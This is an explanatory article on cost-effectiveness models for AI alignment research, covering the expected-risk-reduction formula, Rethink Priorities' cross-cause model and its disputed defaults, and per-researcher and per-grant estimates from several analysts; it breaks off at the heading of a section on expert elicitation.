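# Quantitative Cost-Effectiveness Models That Include AI Alignment Research

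## What does a cost-effectiveness model of alignment research calculate?

A cost-effectiveness model of AI alignment research estimates how much a project reduces existential risk for the money spent on it. Existential risk is the probability of an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as human extinction. Several of the models count only extinction. Charitable research groups, individual donors and a few economists have built such models, mostly from judgements, because nobody can observe both what happens with a research grant and what happens without it.

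*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes alignment research as work on making AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects and under continuing human control. The institute's first funding round drew more than 800 applications and awarded 60 grants. Assessors judged the applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team strength, then passed a shortlist to expert reviewers. A funder can use criteria like these to rank proposals, but not to work out whether one large project is worth ten small ones or whether the money would do more good in another field.

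*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It granted $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant is meant to speed up progress on alignment or produce evidence of why alignment is hard. A cost-effectiveness model has to express both results as a change in risk.

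### Units of risk and cost

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and a project lowers it to 19.8%. The relative reduction is 1% and the absolute reduction is 0.2 percentage points. If the chance were 2%, the same relative reduction would lower it by only 0.02 percentage points. Funders mostly work with absolute reductions, usually measured in basis points (bp) of 0.01 percentage points each. The project reduces the risk by 20 bp in the first case and 2 bp in the second. A basis point is often too coarse for measuring the effect of one person's career, so some writers use the microdoom, an absolute reduction of one in a million, or one hundredth of a basis point.

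An absolute figure also needs a time period. Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, counts the risk that accumulates over the next 120 to 180 years. Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, released the same year, applies a proportional cut to each year's risk. You can convert between the two if you know the period. For example, a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 2% over twenty years, so cutting the yearly risk by a tenth throughout removes about 20 basis points.

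Cost per basis point is then the money spent divided by the expected number of basis points removed, which is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. It can be an average cost, covering everything a field has done so far, or a marginal cost, covering the next dollar or researcher. A funder deciding on a grant needs the marginal cost, which is usually higher. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* divided the field's whole chance of averting disaster by the number of people in the field. A commenter objected that this gives an average rather than a marginal figure. A community of 500 probably has much more than half the chance of a community of 1,000, so the second 500 people add less than the first. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of effort reduces risk by a fixed amount.

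In a hypothetical example, each doubling of the field removes 100 bp, starting from one person. A field of 1,000 people has doubled about ten times and removed about 1,000 bp, an average of 1 bp per person. The next person to join would remove only about another 0.14 bp, so using the average would overstate their contribution about sevenfold.

A marginal figure must also account for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the money. If another donor would have paid for the project anyway, the grant's effect is whatever that donor's money does elsewhere.

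### The general formula

Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities describes a $100 million project with four numbers, and most other models contain some version of them:

- *p*, the probability of effect, is the chance that the project changes the level of risk at all.
- *q*, the probability of good sign, is the chance that the change is a reduction, given that there is a change.
- *r*, the size of success, is the absolute risk removed if the effect is good.
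- *m*, the backfire ratio, is the risk added by a bad effect, as a fraction of *r*.

Together they give

**expected risk reduction = *p* × *r* × [*q* − (1 − *q*) × *m*]**

The part in square brackets subtracts the bad outcomes from the good ones. If a good effect is certain, this part equals 1 and the formula simplifies to *p* × *r*. If backfires are likely enough or large enough, it is negative and the project adds risk on average.

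Take a $100 million project with *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.55, *r* = 5 bp and *m* = 0.5. It can end in three ways:

| Outcome | Probability | Change in risk | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Good effect | 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11 | −5 bp | −0.55 bp |
| Backfire | 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 | +2.5 bp | +0.225 bp |

The contributions sum to a reduction of 0.325 bp, so the project costs about $308 million per basis point. A model that ignores backfire (*m* = 0) gives a reduction of 0.55 bp and a cost of about $182 million per basis point, which makes the same project look about 40% cheaper.

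The example uses the cautious values of *p* and *q* from Duffy's report, but its value of *r* is not cautious. Five basis points for $100 million equals 50 bp per billion dollars, the low end of a scenario that Rethink Priorities labels possible but not conservative. Its most conservative scenario has the same *p* and *q*, but a success is worth 0.5 to 5 bp per billion. Because *r* multiplies everything else, using that range in the example raises the cost per basis point by a factor of 10 to 100.

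### Why modellers use distributions

Nobody knows *r* exactly. Someone might believe it is probably between 1 and 10 bp, and a single estimate of 5 bp hides that uncertainty. Many models therefore use a distribution for each input, which is a range of values with a probability attached to each, and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for every input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution that shows the average and how often the project does nothing or does harm.

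The cross-cause model from Rethink Priorities makes 150,000 draws and randomly decides within each one whether a project succeeds, fails or backfires. It was designed this way because reducing every result to account for failure, such as by 30% for a project with a 30% chance of failing, would hide the risk of wasting the money.

With this method, the project in the worked example has no effect in about 120,000 of 150,000 draws. It lowers the risk in about 16,500 and raises it in about 13,500. A 5 bp reduction is only five chances in ten thousand, so the project prevents a catastrophe in about eight of the 16,500 draws, and it causes one in three or four of the 13,500. The result therefore depends on about a dozen draws, which the formula doesn't show. Counts this small change from one batch to the next, and if the value at stake in each catastrophe also varies enormously, a single draw can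 determine whether the total is positive or negative. Rethink Priorities had this problem. When its model allowed for a long future, the average over 150,000 draws swung between positive and negative, and it stabilized only after billions of draws.

Averaging cost-effectiveness ratios can also mislead. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) estimates the cost of removing risk by funding technical AI safety research, as one benchmark for donors. The median was about $27 million per basis point of risk removed, but the mean was about $94 billion, because the research removed almost no risk in a few draws, which made their cost per basis point enormous. The same simulation gave a mean of 0.136 basis points per million dollars, which inverts to about $7 million per basis point. It is safer to average the risk removed first and then divide the cost by that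 average, as the worked example does.

Simulation does not improve the guesses that go into it. The modeler still has to choose the shape and limits of each distribution, and Rethink Priorities concedes that this choice is somewhat arbitrary where real knowledge is missing. Its model also draws every input independently, which may be wrong. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 1 or 9 bp, and *m* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The averages are the 5 bp and 0.5 of the worked example, and with independent draws the expected reduction is still 0.325 bp. If powerful projects are also the ones that backfire badly, so that the high values always occur together, the expected reduction drops to 0.181 bp. The cost then rises to about $550 million per basis point, even though the average of each input is unchanged.

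### From risk to lives

Many models convert basis points of risk into expected lives saved, for donors who are used to thinking in those terms. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so if the risk is extinction, one basis point equals 8.3 billion × 0.0001, or about 830,000 expected deaths. At $308 million per basis point, the example project costs about $370 per expected life saved. If each person has about forty years left, that is roughly $9 per year of life. Modellers use this last step to express results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the common unit for comparing causes. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost.

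NunoSempere uses about $5,000 as the cost of saving a life through the cheapest global health programmes. The example project looks more than ten times better than that, but with the conservative range for *r*, the estimate becomes roughly $3,700 to $37,000 per life, and the advantage mostly disappears.

These figures cover only people now alive. Counting future generations can make them many times larger, depending on how many people a model assumes will live. Some of the case for spending does not depend on future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use supports far more spending on preventing catastrophes. The conversion into deaths also assumes that the catastrophe is extinction. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe but might leave most people alive, so the figure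 of 830,000 deaths per basis point would not apply to it.

### Three uses of the models

**Comparing alignment grants.** A funder who has already decided to spend on alignment does not need a value for human life or for the future, since it would multiply every grant's estimate equally. The funder needs to know how much more each grant achieves than would have happened anyway. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, from the summer of 2026, estimate the probability that each of a set of AI safety groups achieves a defined outcome at several levels of funding, including none. For Forethought, a research group, the outcome is that two official government or AI company documents cite its new work as a basis for action by the end of 2028. A grant's estimated effect depends heavily on the zero-funding forecast. For Timaeus, a research group that has merged into Resolution, FutureSearch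 judged that the large grants already behind its researchers heavily dilute the effect of a further small one. A funder still has to estimate how much an official citation reduces risk, but anyone can check in 2029 whether the citation happened.

Comparing alignment with other causes requires a common unit of value. The modeler must decide how many DALYs a basis point is worth, how many future people to count, and, if farmed animals are among the candidates, how their suffering compares with human suffering. Coefficient Giving faces this choice between causes. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that it announced the gift in July 2026 to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. Rethink Priorities' 2026 model is for donors who face the same choice, and it rates each fund by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the work the fund supports.

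A price suited to comparing alignment research with health charities can mislead a funder who is choosing between alignment grants. If saving a life costs $5,000, reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth a little over $4 billion, and any project that does it for less beats the health charities. That doesn't mean an alignment funder should pay $3 billion for a basis point when another project offers one for $308 million. NunoSempere suspects that confusing what a reduction is worth with what a funder should pay for it has inflated the valuations of projects aimed at the long-term future. Similarly, NunoSempere notes, a pair of headphones might be worth $6,000 to its owner, but paying that much would be foolish when excellent ones sell for under $500.

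Some models calculate how much to spend in total. They cannot assume constant returns to spending, because the answer would then be either nothing or everything. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) bases its calculation on the risk if nobody spends anything, the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, the speed at which spending removes it, and the value of a life. It values a life at $10 million, the figure American regulators use, which is about 180 years of an average person's consumption. In a rough version of the calculation, if 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01%, and the risk is 1%, then the ratio of safety spending to consumption should be 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

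Those values are deliberately low. In 10 million Monte Carlo runs of the full model, Jones found that optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, with no weight on future generations. In a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Even 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026), some 300 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. The model leaves out the possibility that spending could backfire and raise the risk.

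*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) addresses a similar question about how much computing power should go to safety research. Its reference probability of catastrophe is 75%, compared with 1% in Jones's baseline. It sets the productivity of safety research using a judgement that a twelve-month pause would lower that probability to 40%.

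## How does Rethink Priorities' 2023 model score an alignment project?

Rethink Priorities released its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (CCM) in November 2023, and anyone could run it in a web browser. It scores health charities, campaigns for farmed animals and projects to reduce existential risk by the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) they avert per $1,000. Users can start from a template, such as "Small-scale AI Misalignment Project" or "AI Misalignment Megaproject", and replace its numbers with their own. At the default settings, the megaproject scored about 1,600 in one user's run and about 150 in another's. GiveWell's threshold for recommending a health charity was 21 in both.

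### From inputs to a score

In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on the team's work, Clatterbuck (2024) separates three components: how much a project changes the probability of a catastrophe, how much value the future holds if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and what the project costs. The model combines them in five steps.

1. The user describes the project. The inputs are its cost and the four numbers of the general formula, with the chance of no effect in place of *p*. The user can enter uncertain amounts as distributions.
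2. The user describes the future, with a yearly risk of extinction for each of several periods and a cutoff year after which nothing counts. The default cutoff is 3023, with a population no larger than the Earth can support. A later cutoff brings in further settings, such as how fast people spread through space and how many live around each star.
3. The computer draws a value from each distribution and picks at random whether the project does nothing, helps or harms.
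4. It then determines at random whether a catastrophe happens, and whether the project made the difference.
5. If the project did make the difference, the model counts the years of human life gained or lost before the cutoff. After 150,000 draws it reports the average per $1,000 spent.

A project therefore scores zero unless it changes the risk and that change decides whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction from 20% to 19%. In 80 of 100 possible futures, humanity survives with or without the project, in 19 it dies out either way, and in one the project prevents extinction. Derek Shiller, who wrote the model's overview, explained that a zero means the project averted no disaster, even if it changed the odds of one. The model scores projects in DALYs per $1,000 because the cost per DALY would be infinite in any draw where the project averts nothing.

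Rethink Priorities assumes that a project can change the level of risk for a few decades but not permanently, and this fixed assumption matters a great deal for alignment. A commenter on the overview, calebp, objected that some projects could lower risk for very long periods, for example by helping to build an aligned superintelligence. Shiller suggested setting the risk after the next century very low and treating the project as a small boost to a discovery that would probably have come anyway. Shiller acknowledged that this workaround doesn't suit someone who thinks humanity might survive without ever building such a system.

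The model counts extinction and smaller catastrophes, but not outcomes as bad as extinction in which people survive. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks most existential risk is of that kind and depends on who ends up controlling the world's resources. If he is right, the model leaves out much of the harm that alignment research is meant to prevent. The model also can't represent a project that lowers risk now and raises it later, and Shiller gave a pause as an example.

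The model also treats alignment projects and health charities unevenly. It adds up the benefits of an alignment project year by year for up to a thousand years, but it takes the benefits of a health charity from existing estimates, such as GiveWell's, and adds a range around them. It leaves out any effect that saving lives or giving people cash might have on economic growth over decades. Shiller replied that modelling such side effects would add a lot of noise, and that the choice of which ones to include might determine the answer. That is a reasonable defence of leaving them out, but a later cutoff year still raises the alignment score without changing the health score.

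### The two alignment templates

Users who explored the tool recorded these default settings:

| Setting | Small project | Megaproject |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no effect | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Chance that an effect is good | 70% | 70% |
| Size of a bad effect relative to a good one | 30% | 30% |

With these numbers, the part of the general formula in square brackets is 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61. The megaproject has a 2.7% chance of having any effect, so its expected risk reduction is 0.027 × 0.61, or about 1/60, of the risk a success would remove. For the small project, the fraction is about 1/45.

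If the small project succeeds, it reduces absolute risk by 0.000001 to 0.000055, or 1 to 55 microdooms. Its expected reduction is therefore about 0.02 to 1.2 microdooms. The megaproject costs $8 billion to $20 billion, at least eight times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

The megaproject has the higher chance of doing nothing, which is odd. A commenter pointed this out and said a much larger project ought to be more likely both to succeed and to backfire. A team member agreed with the reasoning and said Rethink Priorities would probably update some of the templates.

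Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, ran the templates at their default settings and posted the scores under Shiller's overview. Some of them were:

| Cause | Template | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI misuse | Small project | 269,000 |
| Nuclear safety | Small project | 48,000 |
| Biorisk | Portfolio | 5,919 |
| Nanotech safety | Megaproject | 3,199 |
| AI alignment | Small project | 1,718 |
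| AI alignment | Megaproject | 1,611 |
| Natural disasters | Small project | 1,558 |
| Chicken welfare | Cage-free campaign | 714 |
| Global health | GiveWell's threshold | 21 |
| Global health | Cash transfers | 2 |

Grilo noticed that alignment research and preventing natural disasters had nearly the same score, although the risk of extinction from natural disasters is arguably tiny. Grilo concluded that the default settings for existential risk deserved very little trust. Shiller agreed, but saw nothing obviously wrong with the result, because much of the value of natural disaster work, at least over the next thousand years, comes from preventing smaller disasters that kill many people without ending humanity.

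The other user's run gave the alignment megaproject 154 DALYs per $1,000. The chicken campaign and GiveWell's threshold scored almost the same as in Grilo's run, at 719 and 21. The megaproject scored more than twice as high as the chicken campaign in Grilo's run, but just over a fifth as high in the other user's.

Rethink Priorities probably changed its settings for existential risk between the two runs, since chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Grilo's scores for existential risk projects varied from run to run, but Grilo thought they had the right order of magnitude. The biorisk portfolio and the nanotech megaproject were also lower in the other run, both by a factor of about 45. The alignment megaproject's budget seems to have changed too. NunoSempere, commenting on the overview, gave its upper limit as $20 billion, while the user whose run scored 154 recorded $28 billion. "The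 CCM's estimate" for alignment is therefore ambiguous unless the version is given.

### How much risk does the megaproject remove?

The settings above don't include how much risk a successful megaproject removes, and the published figures for it conflict. The best-known figure is a 0.6% reduction in existential risk over the next century for $8 billion to $20 billion. Rethink Priorities didn't publish this figure; NunoSempere calculated it in a comment on the overview while arguing that the defaults were too pessimistic.

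The cost per basis point depends on whether the 0.6% is an average over all outcomes or the reduction if the project succeeds. If it is the average, the project removes 60 basis points in expectation, at $133 million to $333 million each. If it is the reduction given success, the expected reduction is one sixtieth of that, or about 1 basis point, and the cost is $8 billion to $20 billion per basis point.

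NunoSempere described the 0.6% as what was left after applying "a bunch of multipliers" to a 3% chance of success, so it was meant as an average. Another commenter, Mo Putera, pointed out that the 3% was actually a 2.7% chance of any effect, which leaves a 1.9% chance of a good one, and that the calculation ignored backfire. The size of the correction depends on which multipliers NunoSempere had already applied. If the calculation used 3% as the chance of a good effect, the expected reduction falls from 60 to about 33 bp. If it had already allowed for the 70% chance that an effect is good, the only remaining correction is to subtract backfire, and the expected reduction falls to about 52 bp.

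In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere cites the 0.6% again and converts it to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. This is an arithmetic error, because at those prices $8 billion to $20 billion would buy 5,000 basis points, or 50 percentage points, of risk reduction.

The scores that users reported offer a rough check on these figures. If the population stays at its present size and nothing else ends it before 3023, removing one basis point of extinction risk saves about 830 million expected years of life. Dividing by the cost per basis point gives the score that each reading implies:

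| Reading of the 0.6% | Expected reduction | Cost per basis point | Implied DALYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all outcomes | 60 bp | $133–333 million | 2,500–6,200 |
| The same, after Putera's corrections | 33–52 bp | $150–600 million | 1,400–5,400 |
| Reduction if the project succeeds | 1 bp | $8–20 billion | 40–100 |
| NunoSempere's later conversion | 5,000 bp | $1.6–4 million | 210,000–520,000 |

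Grilo's score of 1,611 fits the corrected average, while the other user's score of 154 is much closer to the range for 1 bp. This check is approximate. Accounting for later extinction risks would lower the implied scores, and accounting for smaller catastrophes would raise them, but probably not from 100 to 1,611.

Another figure points towards the smaller reduction. According to a line Grilo quoted from the tool, a success lowers absolute risk by between 0.001 and 0.05, or 10 to 500 bp. Grilo did not say which template it came from, but if the line describes the megaproject, the expected reduction is at most about 8 bp, which rules out an average of 60 bp.

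NunoSempere clearly meant 0.6% as an average, but based on the published figures, the model's own default could be anywhere from a few hundred million dollars to several billion per basis point, and it may have changed between versions. A funder willing to pay $1 billion per basis point would accept the megaproject at the low end of that range and reject it at the high end.

### Why the average changed sign

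When users allowed for a future much longer than a thousand years, the average depended on so few draws that its sign could change from one batch to the next. In the small alignment template, the project has a good effect in about 3,800 of the 150,000 draws in a batch. In each of those, it lowers the chance of extinction by at most 55 in a million, so it averts at most 0.2 extinctions per batch on average, and fewer than one batch in five would contain any. Dan Keys, commenting on Shiller's overview, guessed that a typical existential risk project would make a difference in zero to three draws per batch.

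The value at stake in those draws also varies enormously. The model assumes that people spread outwards from the solar system at a constant speed in all directions, so the space they occupy grows with the cube of the distance travelled. Ten times the speed gives a thousand times the volume. (The speed of expansion and the date of extinction affect the value of existential risk work more than any other inputs.)

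Suppose a batch has nine decisive draws. In eight, the project prevents extinction, and each future it saves is worth one unit. In the ninth, it causes extinction and destroys a future that would have been worth 1,000 units because people would have spread ten times as fast. The total is −992. If the project had saved the large future and destroyed one of the small ones, the total would have been over 1,000. As Shiller explained, the most extreme draw determines the sign of the average. If a quarter of a project's effects backfire, about a quarter of batches will have a negative average.

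At the alignment templates' default settings, the proportion is lower. A bad effect is both less likely and smaller than a good one, so it is less likely to change whether a catastrophe happens. Among the draws where the project makes a difference, it causes a catastrophe in about one in nine (0.09 out of 0.79). If a single draw dominates each batch, about one batch in nine will have a negative average, even though the project's expected value is positive.

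The thousand-year cutoff produces a milder version of the same pattern. In the run that gave the megaproject 154 DALYs per $1,000, the project had no effect in more than 99.6% of draws. The middle 99.9% of outcomes contributed only 27 of the 154 DALYs, and the middle 99% contributed none.

The sign changes are a flaw in the sampling, which Keys suggested fixing by splitting the calculation in two. One part would use all 150,000 draws to estimate the value of avoiding extinction. The other would calculate the change in the probability of extinction directly, as the general formula does, and the model would then combine the two. Every draw would then help estimate the value of the future, instead of nearly all of them coming out as zero.

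Another commenter asked why the team had used simulation when the model looked like a product of a few distributions that could be solved exactly. Shiller answered that exact methods restrict what a model can include, and that the team expected the model to change. Michael Dickens, who had worked on the CCM as a contractor, said that the team had lacked the capacity to build reliable numerical methods; he later wrote some without pay, but hadn't used them to run the CCM. Rethink Priorities chose to allow larger samples, up to billions of draws. It also wanted the full spread of outcomes for the risk-averse decision rules it was testing alongside the model.

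More draws do not correct the estimate if inputs that the CCM treats as independent are related. Rethink Priorities noted that if backfires tended to coincide with fast expansion, the true expected value could be massively negative. It had no particular reason to expect such a link, but also no evidence against one.

### The dispute over the defaults

NunoSempere thought both alignment templates were too pessimistic, with far too small an effect for the small project and only a 3% chance of success for the one costing $8 billion or more.

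Shiller replied that the team was fairly pessimistic about what money can do by itself. If alignment is very hard, it may not be solvable in the time available, however much is spent. If it is easy, others will solve it anyway. The money matters only if the difficulty lies in between and AI companies and governments adopt the solution. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the difficulty is in that range and, if it is, a 15% chance that a solution is found and adopted because of the project. The project then has a 3% chance of making a difference. Someone who finds 3% absurdly low might not object to either of the numbers used to calculate it.

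That argument makes a low number plausible, but it doesn't favour 3% over 10%. Shiller conceded that the chance of an effect could plausibly be somewhat higher, and the chance that the effect is good lower, because a few billion dollars is likely to "shake things up" even if the results disappoint. If the chance of an effect is 10% and the chance that it is good is 55%, with backfires still 30% as large, the expected reduction is about two and a half times the default, and the chance of making things worse rises from 0.8% to 4.5%. Shiller also pointed out that the template doesn't specify who spends the money. An outside billionaire might find it harder to get expertise and cooperation than the federal government or people already in the field.

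One commenter called the model's thousand-year cutoff extremely short for someone who cares about the long-term future, and several times too long for someone making a common-sense case for reducing risk. The team described the cutoff as a compromise.

calebp raised a different problem: many users will never change the defaults, including some of the people whom Rethink Priorities most wanted to influence. In calebp's view the defaults were also far from what people who had thought hard about these topics believed. Shiller called the first point fair. The team had set out to provide fairly authoritative numbers, had struggled to agree on them, and had decided to disown the defaults instead. They were the best guesses of team members, and the process behind them "wasn't always principled or systematic". A setting as exact as 97.3% gives no hint of that.

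calebp wanted Rethink Priorities to commission values from researchers who could explain them. Shiller suggested offering several sets of defaults that reflected different views, so that users could switch between them. That would have helped, because a user who saw the megaproject's score move from 150 to 1,600 at the click of a button would be less likely to quote either number.

People kept using the defaults after Rethink Priorities disowned them. NunoSempere's list of past estimates, published in 2026, attributes the 0.6% to Rethink Priorities' "default parameters", with the caveat that it was meant as an illustration and not as a threshold for funding. The list thus treats a critic's quick calculation from placeholder settings as Rethink Priorities' estimate of the cost of a basis point, and that figure was about 80 times too low.

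## Where do estimates of the risk removed by research come from?

The general formula includes the risk that a successful project removes, which nobody can measure directly. Modellers therefore start with something easier to picture, such as the achievements of the whole field or the cost of solving alignment completely, and use it to estimate the effect of one grant or career.

### From the whole field down

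To model one researcher directly, you would multiply the chance that the researcher's approach is sound by the chance that it averts a catastrophe nobody else would have averted. The answer is so small that few people could tell if it were ten times too high. NunoSempere prefers to guess what the whole AI safety community has achieved, which is large enough to have intuitions about, and to divide the community's cost by that:

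**cost per basis point = (people × yearly cost per person × years worked) ÷ basis points removed**

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed by the community | 0.01% (1 bp) | 2% (200 bp) |
| People | 300 | 10,000 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Average career so far | 3 years | 7 years |

The simulation gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. This is narrower than the range of about $0.3 million to $10.5 billion from combining the most and least favourable ends of all four input ranges, because a simulation rarely draws four extremes at once. In the middle of the input ranges, 1,700 people at $100,000 a year for 4.6 years cost about $800 million. The simulation's median of $27 million per basis point therefore corresponds to a field that has reduced the risk by about 30 basis points, or 0.3 percentage points.

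NunoSempere based the headcount on a 2022 count by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which found 100 to 800 full-time workers in the field. NunoSempere raised that range because interest has grown since then and because some research outside the field is useful for safety. No similar data supports the range for risk removed. NunoSempere reasoned that the reduction was not completely insignificant, so it had to be above 0.01%, and that it was definitely below 5%, so 2% seemed a reasonable upper limit.

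SoGive, the charity research group that commissioned the work, disagreed with all four inputs. It suspected that the community had removed more risk than assumed, with fewer people and much shorter careers, all of which would lower the cost per basis point. It also suspected that each person cost more, which would raise that cost.

The method's main weakness is that it gives an average cost, not a marginal one. If each doubling of the field, starting from one person, removes the same amount of risk, the marginal cost in a field of 1,700 people is about 7.4 times the average. This would raise the median from $27 million to about $200 million.

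NunoSempere nevertheless uses the average as a benchmark for new grants, arguing that a funder can still buy work at least as good as the average through MATS, a programme that selects and trains AI safety researchers. If a few outstanding people produce most of the field's impact, a selective programme may well beat the average, which would offset some of the gap, though nobody has estimated how much. The field has also grown since the estimate. In the middle case, the whole community's past work cost $800 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit in 2026.

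### Returns per doubling

Marginal estimates usually assume this fixed reduction per doubling, known as logarithmic returns. The idea is that people do the most promising work first, so later additions achieve less.

Suppose a field has *N* researchers and a doubling would remove an amount of risk *D*. Adding one person takes the field log₂(1 + 1/*N*) of the way to a doubling, which for any sizeable field is close to 1.44/*N*. So

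**risk removed by one more researcher ≈ 1.44 × *D* ÷ *N***

Doubling a field of *N* people removes an amount of risk *D*, which is an average of *D*/*N* per newcomer. The first newcomer removes 1.44 times that average, and the last removes 0.72 times.

One way to estimate *D*, the risk removed by each doubling of the field, is to guess how much risk a very large field would remove. Suppose a field of 100,000 people would remove 20 percentage points. Growing from one person to 100,000 takes 16.6 doublings, so each doubling removes 1.2 points. One more researcher would then remove about 49 microdooms in a field of 350 and about 5 in a field of 3,500.

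Working backwards from past achievements is hard because a logarithmic curve has no natural starting point. If a field of 1,700 people has removed 30 bp of risk and you count from one person, the field has doubled 10.7 times, and each doubling removed 2.8 bp. If you count from 50 people because you think nothing useful happened before then, it has doubled only 5.1 times, and each doubling removed 5.9 bp. Starting from 50 therefore also roughly doubles the estimate of how much risk the next researcher would remove.

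Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, applied the curve to a single career. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between safety research and earning money to donate, and wanted a deliberately sceptical estimate. The main inputs were:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of that risk removed per doubling of research | 5% |
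| Research by this person, adjusted for inexperience | 1.7 years |
| Research by the whole field | 15,000 years |
| Chance that nobody equally good would fill the job | 30% |
| People at stake, present and future | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities | $4,000 |

The career is short because Hazem assumes it ends in about 2033 with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any intellectual work a person can. Someone who graduates in May 2029 has 3.6 working years before then. Junior researchers also produce less, so Hazem counted each of the first two years as 0.3 of a normal year and each of the next two as 0.7, using a study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output.

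The steps are then:

1. 1.7 years out of 15,000, multiplied by 1.44, is 0.016% of a doubling.
2. At 5% per doubling, that removes about 0.0008% of the AI risk.
3. With an AI risk of 0.75%, the absolute reduction is 0.06 microdooms.
4. Multiplying by the 30% chance of not being replaceable leaves 0.018 microdooms.
5. With 90 billion people at stake, that is about 1,650 expected lives, which would cost $6.6 million to save through GiveWell's charities.

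Hazem reports $13.6 million, about twice what the stated inputs give. Hazem then raises the figure to $18.4 million, because health donations are worth less if AI is likely to end poverty within a few years. Spread over 3.6 years, this comes to $5.1 million a year. By this calculation, anyone who cannot donate that much to GiveWell each year would do more good as a safety researcher. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the research does harm.

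The 0.75% figure was wrong. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but in May 2026 a member pointed out that the group's estimate, from 2022, was 25%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and had probably not checked the number. Since the result is proportional to the risk, using 25% would raise the result 33-fold, to about $450 million per career, if nothing else changed. Hazem left the post uncorrected but added a warning that other numbers might be wrong too, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

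The weakest input is the 5% per doubling. It comes from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that suggested 5% to 10%. Hazem says that nobody has measured this number and that the choice of 5% was made up. Lowering it to 3% should cut the result by two fifths, to about $3 million a year. Hazem reports a drop to $1 million, however, so the calculator probably does something that the post doesn't describe.

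### The cost of solving the problem

A modeller can also estimate how much it would cost to solve alignment completely and how likely the world is to spend that much. Michael Dickens (2026) took this approach in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* to compare two kinds of work. General alignment means getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any goal at all without killing everyone. Alignment to animals means making sure the goal includes animal welfare.

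Dickens puts the cost of solving general alignment between $1 billion and $1 trillion, with a 75% chance that it is above $32 billion. Money already spent and money still to come make up the total investment, and

**chance of solving alignment = chance that total investment exceeds the cost**

The result was 12%. Dickens would have guessed slightly higher, perhaps 20%, but did not adjust the inputs to match that guess.

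Someone who doesn't know the cost even to the nearest factor of ten is in effect assuming logarithmic returns, where each doubling of investment adds the same amount to the chance of success. Dickens gives a 25% chance that the cost lies between $1 billion and $32 billion, a span of five doublings. If you spread the 25% evenly over them, each doubling adds five percentage points. A 12% chance of success then corresponds to a total investment of about $5.3 billion, and another billion would add about 1.2 points.

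To estimate the effect of an extra grant, however, Dickens gives every dollar an equal share of the credit for a solution, because trying to model the chance that extra money tips the problem from unsolved to solved "made the math weird". If a solution costs $100 billion, a $100 million grant gets credit for 0.1% of it, even if total investment falls far short and the problem stays unsolved. Like NunoSempere's calculation, this is an average.

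The comparison between the two kinds of work depends on four numbers:

- Alignment to animals is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve than general alignment.
- A dollar spent on it attracts further spending, which multiplies its effect by 1 to 10. Almost nobody has spent anything on this work so far, whereas general alignment is already well known and gets no such bonus.
- The work matters only if general alignment succeeds, which has a 12% chance.
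- It also matters only if an aligned AI would not be good for animals anyway, which has a 30% chance.

The two ranges average roughly 12 and 4, and 12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.3 is about 1.7. Dickens therefore estimates that a dollar makes 1.7 times as much useful progress on alignment to animals as on general alignment, with a 90% range of 0.22 to 5.1. Past spending on general alignment helps to set the 12%, and the near absence of past spending on alignment to animals justifies the multiplier. Replacing the 12% with the 20% that Dickens would have guessed raises the ratio to 2.8.

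In a separate comparison that counts only each approach's benefits to animals, alignment to animals comes out 2.7 times better than general alignment. Without the multiplier, general alignment comes out 1.5 times better. Dickens chose the multiplier by intuition and considers the overall result a close call.

The absolute cost of alignment doesn't affect either comparison, because only the relative cost matters. This makes the model more robust for choosing between the two kinds of work, but it also means that the model can't give a cost per basis point of risk removed. Dickens would need a more defensible range for the absolute cost to estimate that, because the current range spans a factor of a thousand.

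### Asking experts

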